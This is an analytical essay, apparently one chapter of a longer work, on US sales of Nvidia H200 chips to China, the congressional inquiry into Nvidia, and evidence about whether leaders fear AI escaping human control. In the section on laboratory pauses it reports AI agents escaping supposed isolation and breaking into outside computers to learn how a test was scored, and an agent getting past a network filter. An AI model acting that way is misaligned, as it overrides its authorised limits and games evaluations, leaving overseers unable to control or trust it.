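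Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Oddly, the rule meant a Chinese company could now apply for H200s to use in Shanghai with some chance of approval, but officials would still normally refuse it the same chips for a data centre in Singapore.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

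American law keeps export licence applications confidential unless a congressional committee finds that secrecy is against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used that exception to publish the applications for China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there. BIS had approved 879,868 of them (about 26 percent) between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

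The published approvals include these buyers, counting their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Did the committee identify it as being on the Pentagon's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | about 150,000 | No |
| Didi | 99,780 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

The list names companies that the Pentagon alleges have ties to the Chinese military. The four listed companies in the table account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. Outlook India reports that Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Being on the list does not prove that a company will use a given chip for the army, and Alibaba and Tencent are mainly known for shopping, games and cloud computing. But Commerce was approving large sales to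 companies that the Pentagon considered a military risk. In *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, Goel quotes Commerce's defence that the January rule had added significant national security requirements.

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. The Hindustan Times notes that the approved orders were still listed as "not shipped". Outlook India cites a Reuters report from May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 and none had received any. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In an August filing to the American securities regulator, Nvidia said the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*. In November, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was briefly out of office, the company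 announced it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

Nvidia's reported revenue from China fits this account badly. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), the company reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from licensed sales to China, although such shipments had made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. At the price MIRI gives for the older H100, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips. The deliveries may have come after Kessler spoke, and the revenue could include other licensed chips. Even 77,000 deliveries would leave most of the approved chips undelivered.

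Asked in December 2025 whether China would let its companies buy the H200, Nvidia's Huang said he had "no clue" (Taipei Times, 2025). Feith suggests several explanations for the slow deliveries. Some Chinese officials may want to force AI companies to use chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Others may be holding out for Blackwells, or may see no need for the H200 because Chinese companies already get better chips by smuggling, renting or buying abroad.

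The small number of deliveries is poor evidence of American restraint, because the United States had approved the sales and the Chinese government was one of the obstacles. The approvals are better evidence of what the United States was willing to do.

The approved H200 sales were large by Chinese standards. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. On the rough assumption that one B300 is equivalent to four H200s, the approved chips were equivalent to about 220,000 B300s. That is more than even the highest estimate of Huawei's output for the year, but only about 3 percent of the 6.89 million B300 equivalents that the institute expected the United States to produce. Critics can therefore argue that BIS was ready to more than double China's supply of new legal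 chips, though BIS can reply that America's lead was never in doubt.

At MIRI's price for the H100, all the approved chips would have sold for about $27 billion, a large sum for Nvidia. A 25 percent fee would have brought the federal government roughly $7 billion, around a thousandth of what it spends in a year, so revenue alone can hardly explain the decision. Still, the fee gives the government a direct financial incentive to license each sale.

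### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

While officials argued about chips going to China, Chinese companies were also renting chips in other countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand. Feith told the Senate in June that governments had known about this for years and had not dealt with it.

BIS issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data centre later starts selling that much computing to a Chinese company, its operator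 needs permission. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts this to the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s. BIS had approved a hundred times as many H200s for Alibaba alone. The two policies are compatible, because both require case-by-case licences and the new rule also covers rented Blackwells. But issuing both in the same year suggests that Chinese computing power was not the US government's greatest fear.

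Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see an unusually high risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule imposes similar requirements on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting.

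Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a provision under which an exporter is presumed to know of a forbidden use if a data centre won't say who its customers are. Sellers therefore gain less by avoiding questions. Katten also reports BIS's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. BIS had loosened the controls in January, and ten months later other parts of the same administration were writing its rules, which suggests that the United States was not acting as one in any simple sense.

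Congress was trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, one of several bills that Feith supports, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and make Commerce notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to rented computing. The MATCH Act would push Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking tools as tightly as the United States does. Feith says Japanese and Dutch companies still sell China tools and servicing, undercutting American firms, so this is a clear case in which other suppliers can replace American ones.

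The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, both had bipartisan support but were not yet law in early December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Two accounts of the American interest

Huang argues mainly that banning Nvidia's sales in China would help Chinese chipmakers. He says Huawei would get the market to itself, improve its chips and end up competing with Nvidia abroad. He also says that allowing the sales would keep Chinese developers building on American technology and preserve the United States' influence over them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that the United States should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than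 any other country.

Huang accepts that sales need some security limits. But in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, he told journalists that export restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI and that the Chinese would refuse deliberately weakened chips. He has an obvious financial interest in selling to China, and once complained that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American industry. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the plan to drug dealing, in which the seller gains power over customers by getting them addicted.

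Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, thinks the plan cannot work. In a January 2026 essay that The Korea Times quotes, he wrote that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, that this will take many years, and that chips sold in the meantime give China "a big boost". Amodei has a commercial interest too, since Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones.

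Feith supports this by pointing to solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail. China came to dominate all three although the United States never imposed comparable export controls on them, so a ban can't be the reason Beijing wants to supply itself. The argument is persuasive about China's motives but less so about how quickly it can become self-sufficient. A ban can still push customers who would have preferred Nvidia to Huawei, giving Huawei the revenue and experience it needs to improve.

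He also rejects market share in chips as the measure of success. Chinese companies with more American chips could train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell both worldwide. Nvidia would keep its customers, but American companies that sell competing models and cloud services would lose customers to the Chinese companies.

The evidence that controls have slowed China is stronger for chips than for AI models. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, the gap may reach 17 times by 2027, and Huawei's newest chip is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that controls are turning Huawei into an equal. But if MIRI is right that the nearest Chinese developer could catch up in about six months, Huang can fairly say that the controls haven't kept China far behind in models.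 Smuggling may be part of the reason. Feith cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing power.

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 give some support to both Huang and Amodei. If Chinese officials were protecting Huawei, they evidently agreed with Huang that American chips would hold it back. But by restricting purchases they also prevented the dependence he was counting on, much as Amodei predicted. Huang's plan needs a buyer who either doesn't notice that the sales are meant to create dependence or can't resist buying anyway, and the Chinese government had noticed.

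The case for selling chips to Chinese companies also depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If the competition will last for decades, keeping Chinese developers on American technology could be worth more than a few years' advantage in computing. But if the next few years will decide the competition, a chip delivered now strengthens a Chinese laboratory in time to affect the outcome, while the slower harm to Huawei comes too late. Grinberg argues that governments at war weigh trade with an enemy in much the same way.

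Senators have not split neatly by party over selling advanced chips to China. After a closed meeting with Huang in December 2025, the Republican Mike Rounds called the discussion healthy, while another Republican, John Kennedy, remained sceptical of the sales. In June 2026, after the president had allowed the sales, his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told the Senate that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. A month later Kessler, another official in the administration, reported to the House on the first H200 deliveries.

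### What Nvidia says it knew

Huang declined to testify before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). He appeared on 3 December, after closed interviews in the House that week. He conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said this happened far down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer". He also said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology.

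Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips. American officials are investigating whether it or its affiliates diverted chips to China. Nobody has proved this, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof either but was still looking.

Jensen Huang told senators that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed some time in 2024, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. In June 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sale list. Huang testified that Teter did so after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he heard about the listing only "sometime later", could not recall when, and learned the details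 the week of the hearing.

The listing counts in Nvidia's favour, because the company gave up a customer without waiting for investigators to reach a conclusion. But if Huang's account is accurate, the company's lawyers cut off Megaspeed months before Nvidia's chief executive publicly ruled out diversion, and he may not have known they had done so. In companies, as in states, the people who see a warning are not always the ones who decide or speak publicly.

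Huang said in his written statement that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. A company that had hardly checked its customers could also say this truthfully. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said after Teter's testimony that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video-game chip company. Lawmakers also said that Teter had contradicted Huang. These are political opponents' accounts of private interviews, so they are better evidence of what Congress suspects than of what Nvidia did.

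Huang explained that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" where Nvidia stood in geopolitics. This is surprising, because Nvidia had redesigned its products for China at least twice in response to security rules. He said the company had since appointed a chief compliance officer and a head of global intelligence, created a board committee on export controls, and deployed software to detect smuggling. He argued that no single company could stop smuggling without the government's help.

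The government was not united about Nvidia either. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports Huang's testimony that Vice President JD Vance had assured Nvidia's board that his return would pose no security risk. On the day of the hearing, Trump wrote that if Congress found nothing, it should end the matter and let Huang continue growing Nvidia, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Huang said he had given $25 million towards the president's new White House ballroom and that Trump had asked for nothing in return for supporting him. This shows that a company like Nvidia can reach a president much more easily than Toshiba Machine's managers could when they had to deceive their trade ministry, but it doesn't show that donations shaped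 the licences.

The inquiry was widening when the hearing ended. Huang was due to appear before the House Intelligence Committee the following week, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate on 17 December, according to RTTNews' *Huang Admits In Bipartisan Grilling AI Chips Were Likely Smuggled To China* (2026). The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena in case Lutnick did not appear.

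### Which danger the policy was about

Both sides of this dispute say they are defending the national interest, by which they mean roughly that the United States should stay ahead of China. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, called AI a race that the country must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said that nobody she knew wanted the Chinese military using American AI technology against the United States. Both statements appear in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Warren also called for limits on unrestrained AI development, but she opposed the chip sales because of the Chinese military.

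Feith comes closer to describing a danger that both countries would share. He describes Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as a warning of what AI could do in cyberattacks, and expects similar warnings in biology. An engineered disease could spread to the country that supplied the chips. Yet he uses Mythos to argue for keeping such capabilities from an adversary, and treats American companies' development of them as something to protect.

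The chip sales are therefore a fair test of how a great power behaves when it fears that a rival will gain on it. The United States refused to sell China the best American chips but agreed to sell the next best, as expected of a state that wants to stay ahead and thinks it can. Khrushchev's government similarly gave China an outdated missile. This evidence suggests that ordinary rivalry limits aid but does not prevent it, and that the limit changes with trade talks, lobbying and scandal.

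The sales are a much weaker test of what leaders would do if they expected an uncontrollable AI to kill their own citizens. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the officials who approved the H200 sales did not expect this, and nothing in the January rule suggests that they did. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite the ban on Blackwells as evidence either, because a government that cared only about its lead would also have imposed it.

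The approved sales would still have been dangerous by the standard in MIRI's draft treaty, which prohibits training runs of 10²⁴ operations or more. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If Alibaba had received its 75,000 chips, linked them and run them at 40 percent of full speed, it could have completed a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over nine hours. A run ten times larger, the level GPT-4 passed in 2023, would have taken about four days. BIS approved Alibaba's order while asking in detail about American chip supplies and the company's customers.

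A policy built around loss of control would also have to cover American companies, since an AI that escaped from one of their data centres would be no safer than one that escaped from a Chinese company's. But the November rule lets an American company send advanced chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if it serves no large customer from a restricted country and files a monthly report.

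## What statements, surveys and simulation exercises show about belief in the danger

The argument from self-interest depends on leaders believing that AI could escape human control. The licences for Nvidia's H200 show what American officials were willing to sell, but not whether anyone in the White House holds that belief. People have looked for evidence of it in leaders' public statements, AI companies' responses when their own systems misbehaved, polls and war games. Most of this evidence concerns building AI or regulating it at home, so it bears only indirectly on helping someone else's project.

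### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, but the effort stalled, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese spokesman who confirmed the agreement spoke of promoting AI as well as governing it, and named no particular danger.

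In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the "risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for reporting "SI incidents", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the term AI. Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports.

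The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including today's chatbots, so two governments can hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue without either accepting that the kind of machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear is possible.

The incident channel was also vague. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to compare methods for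 testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

A working channel could help a supplier, which might otherwise never learn that a customer's project had gone wrong. But neither government has promised to stop supplying a project after an alert. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing in July, had advised negotiators to keep export controls out of the talks so that officials could concentrate on technical risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. That may well be the best way to keep the talks going, but it would also mean that they don't address aid.

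Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary of the meeting, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on one substantial point, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

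If Bessent described it accurately, the agreement builds on one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements address the danger that armies will hand decisions to machines. A government could worry a lot about that and still doubt that an AI would ever resist being switched off.

On 20 November, Trump said of super intelligence that "it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would therefore set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

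### What the leaders' words reveal

This was a change of tone for Trump. He had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and was doing so as late as September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the day after that month's summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good, but also said that "we have to watch it".

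Trump may have become more worried during the autumn. KJZZ notes that a growing number of technology outages had put him under pressure at home and led him to replace the White House cyber director. But he didn't connect the danger to American exports. At the briefing where he announced the guardrails, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He added that he could accept selling none, though China would then make its own. Bessent likewise told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, which addresses rivalry more than loss of control.

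Chinese officials have talked about loss of control for longer and more consistently. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese standards committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 was much more specific, listing the possibility of AI copying itself, acquiring outside resources and power, and trying to take control from humans. Officials in Beijing have therefore at least read about the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

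It's hard to infer from this how worried China's leaders are. The Communist Party would want AI under human control even if extinction were impossible, because it also wants to control what AI systems tell Chinese citizens. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and could gain from rules that slow the country in the lead. It can also ask for cooperation on safety and more computing power at the same time. Days before Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, his foreign and commerce ministries had criticised the new American limits on renting chips remotely.

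Trump, by contrast, has reasons to sound more confident than he is. He has promised Americans leadership in AI, and the companies building it are important to the economy. An official who is privately terrified might also keep quiet to avoid a panic. Public statements in both countries could therefore overstate or understate the fear. They also leave out how likely leaders think a disaster is, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can call for human control as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

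On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the paper on deterring superintelligence projects and was now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk of losing control. VOA quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humans could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. This warning can't have been convenient for Meta, which makes it more believable. But Wang was still running AI development at a company that competes to build the most advanced systems. People who sincerely believe in the danger can still find many ways to justify continuing, for example by hoping to build the technology more safely than others would.

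### When the laboratories paused

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' skill at cyberattacks. In August, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation that found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

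OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models close to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI started the delayed run on 28 August and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

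OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

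These pauses are some of the best evidence for the argument from self-interest, because both companies gave up time in a fierce competition. Toshiba Machine's managers, by contrast, reportedly burned their files. But the pauses came only after the models had broken into other people's computers, and most lasted weeks. The companies may also have been trying to avoid lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of worried customers, which can lead managers to pause whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

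Pausing one's own work also differs from refusing to aid someone else's. OpenAI could read its agents' messages, find out what went wrong and decide when to start again. A chipmaker or a foreign government usually sees only an order, and its customer has a reason to hide any accident that might stop the next delivery. A developer that pauses also keeps its chips, staff and models, whereas a supplier that refuses may permanently lose the customer to a competitor.

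However, a supplier with many other customers can lose less by refusing one of them than a developer loses by pausing, because the supplier gives up one contract while the developer delays its main product. If a customer's AI had caused visible damage, a supplier might well stop deliveries for a while, especially if the public knew about it. The companies' behaviour gives some reason to expect this, but little reason to expect a supplier to refuse while the danger is only predicted.

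### What experts and the public believe

Experts take the danger seriously, though their estimates are rough. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked others for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 percent.

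The second number shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the researchers were evidently responding partly to the wording. Only about 15 percent of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Still, a minister who wants to know whether the danger is real can't dismiss the concern as the opinion of a few eccentrics.

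Many ordinary Americans are worried too. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether AI could threaten civilisation, and 61 percent agreed. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The second poll is weaker evidence of fear than it may seem, because campaigners chose the question and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that a technology should be safe first.

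Comparable polls about extinction are harder to find in China. In spring 2024, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 percent said yes, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country's population, and people can like AI products while fearing what a later system might do. But the gap suggests that China's leaders face less public pressure to be cautious.

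Public opinion is also an unreliable guide to what governments will export. KJZZ reported that voters from both American parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres in the November 2026 midterm elections, but critics complained about noise and environmental damage. A president could respond by restricting construction at home and still approve chips for an ally. None of these polls covers the officials who license exports, whose beliefs matter most.

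### Whether fear is rising

Fear of uncontrolled AI could lead selfish states to pause, and Roussel and colleagues claim that this fear is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They also cite a statement by leading scientists and company heads comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They add that governments responded. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration at the British summit at Bletchley Park the next month, and a group of governments agreed in May 2024 to link their new AI safety institutes.

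That is a fair description of 2023 and early 2024, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* appeared in May 2026, and a record of government action that stops in 2024 omits the United States' later reversal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the following month the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

Roussel and colleagues' polling evidence has a similar problem. They treat the Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroborating the Future of Life Institute's 64 percent, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll was conducted more than two years earlier and asked a different question. To find out whether fear is rising, pollsters have to ask similar people the same question repeatedly. The Pew Research Center has done this by asking Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose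 from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, then leveled off and was 50 percent in 2025. Pew's question also covers much milder worries than extinction, such as losing a job.

The events of late 2026 support Roussel and colleagues' argument more strongly than the evidence they had when they wrote. Two leading companies had paused some of their training, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI incidents, and a president who had mocked guardrails was promising some. It's too early to tell whether this will last. The enthusiasm of 2023 quickly produced institutions, but a change of president was enough to reverse much of American policy.

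Even a lasting increase in fear might not bring a pause closer. In the model, a government's decision depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win. News that makes AI seem more dangerous often makes it seem more powerful too, which makes winning more attractive. If a government comes to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as it had thought and winning twice as good, the ratio stays the same and so does its decision. A poll about risk alone can't detect this, because it doesn't measure how much people think their country would gain.

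### What war games can show

In a war game, people play leaders in an invented crisis, and organisers watch what they decide. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 games of the war game Intelligence Rising in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams of players represent governments and leading technology companies, and each team chooses how to develop AI as the technology becomes more capable.

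International agreements appeared repeatedly in these games, but they were often hard to sustain. Racing tended to make the situation less stable, and weak cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the outcome. The players thus recognised that cooperation was useful, which fits the models in which states face a problem of trust. But the findings draw on the facilitators' experience of running the games, so they are more useful for identifying common patterns than for estimating how often real governments would cooperate or share technology.

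The best-known recent exercises are the roughly 25 games that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues ran while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast published in April 2025. The forecast has two endings. In one, an American committee sees signs that its most advanced AI is deceiving its makers but narrowly votes to keep using it, because a Chinese project is close behind. In the other, the Americans slow down and later reach an agreement with China. The story illustrates how leaders who know about the danger might still disagree about it, but it isn't evidence of which choice is more likely, because its writers chose both endings. The Chinese project also steals the American model, so the story is more useful for studying security than willing aid.

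People who join a game about AI risk know that the organisers have probably planned a disaster. They don't stand to lose an election or a naval base, and nobody dies if they are wrong, so they may be more careful or more reckless than real leaders. The organisers also decide how dangerous the AI is. If the rules make careless development nearly always lead to catastrophe, players who learn the rules will become cautious, and the result will reflect the organisers' view of the risk.

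A game designed for the purpose could still test the argument from self-interest. Organisers could ask former export officials to play the earlier case of the careless ally that wants 100,000 chips. They could tell some groups that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent and others that it is 50 percent, and introduce a second seller in half of the games. Comparing the groups would show how high the risk must be before officials refuse, and how readily a competitor changes their minds. The results would help predict what leaders would do if they believed in the danger, but wouldn't reveal what they actually believe.

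### Making a promise of restraint believable

A supplier's decision also depends on what it believes about other suppliers. In the earlier example of two countries selling the same chips, both could fear a disaster and still sell if each thought the other was more than 60 percent likely to sell. Each therefore has a reason to prove that its restraint is genuine.

The most careful treatment of this problem is by Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, who study a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they wouldn't attack first to stop it from getting such AI. Their answer starts from the idea of a costly signal, an action that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. They divide such signals into four kinds according to when the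 government pays:

- **Tying hands:** it pays only if it breaks the promise, for example by losing its reputation.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at the start and can't get the money back.
- **Installment costs:** it goes on paying for as long as the promise lasts.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later if it keeps its word.

They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible to break the promise later.

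Judged this way, the results of the Shenzhen meeting were weak signals. Neither government put the agreement on military AI in writing, so either could easily deny or reinterpret it. The joint guardrails had no published terms that anyone could break. A government with no intention of restraining itself could have made both announcements.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with promises about powerful AI. The first is that the country making the promise might become so strong that penalties which seem large today would no longer matter to it. An aggressive government could therefore pretend to be restrained until it was dominant, then break its promise. The second is that leaders change their minds and new ones take office, so an adversary may trust the current president completely and still worry about the next one.

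The first difficulty is less serious for a promise to refuse aid, since selling chips abroad rarely makes the seller dominant. The second is at least as serious, because American chip policy has changed so often since 2022 that another supplier would be unwise to treat a president's promise as permanent. A law would be harder to reverse, which is one advantage of the bills that would let Congress review the most sensitive licences.

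Voters could also make a promise not to aid dangerous AI development more believable in some cases. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. But breaking a promise not to arm a rival would anger many Americans, as the Senate's treatment of Nvidia suggests. The same voters might hardly notice a sale to a careless ally. Domestic politics would then make the promise believable mainly where rivalry already discourages aid.

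Complete trust isn't necessary. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary is usually uncertain whether the United States could dominate it, so even a modest increase in its confidence that it won't be dominated might be enough to prevent an attack. If each of the two chip suppliers saw a 70 percent chance that the other would sell, a signal that lowered this estimate to 50 percent would be enough. They could start by opening their export licence records, giving advance notice of large sales, and accepting inspectors, whose continuing cost would show commitment. The chips that Belfield describes, which a buyer couldn't link into a cluster large enough for the biggest training runs, would come closer to a foreclosure guarantee. A later government couldn't use chips already built with that limit to help a dangerous project unless someone found a way to remove the limit.
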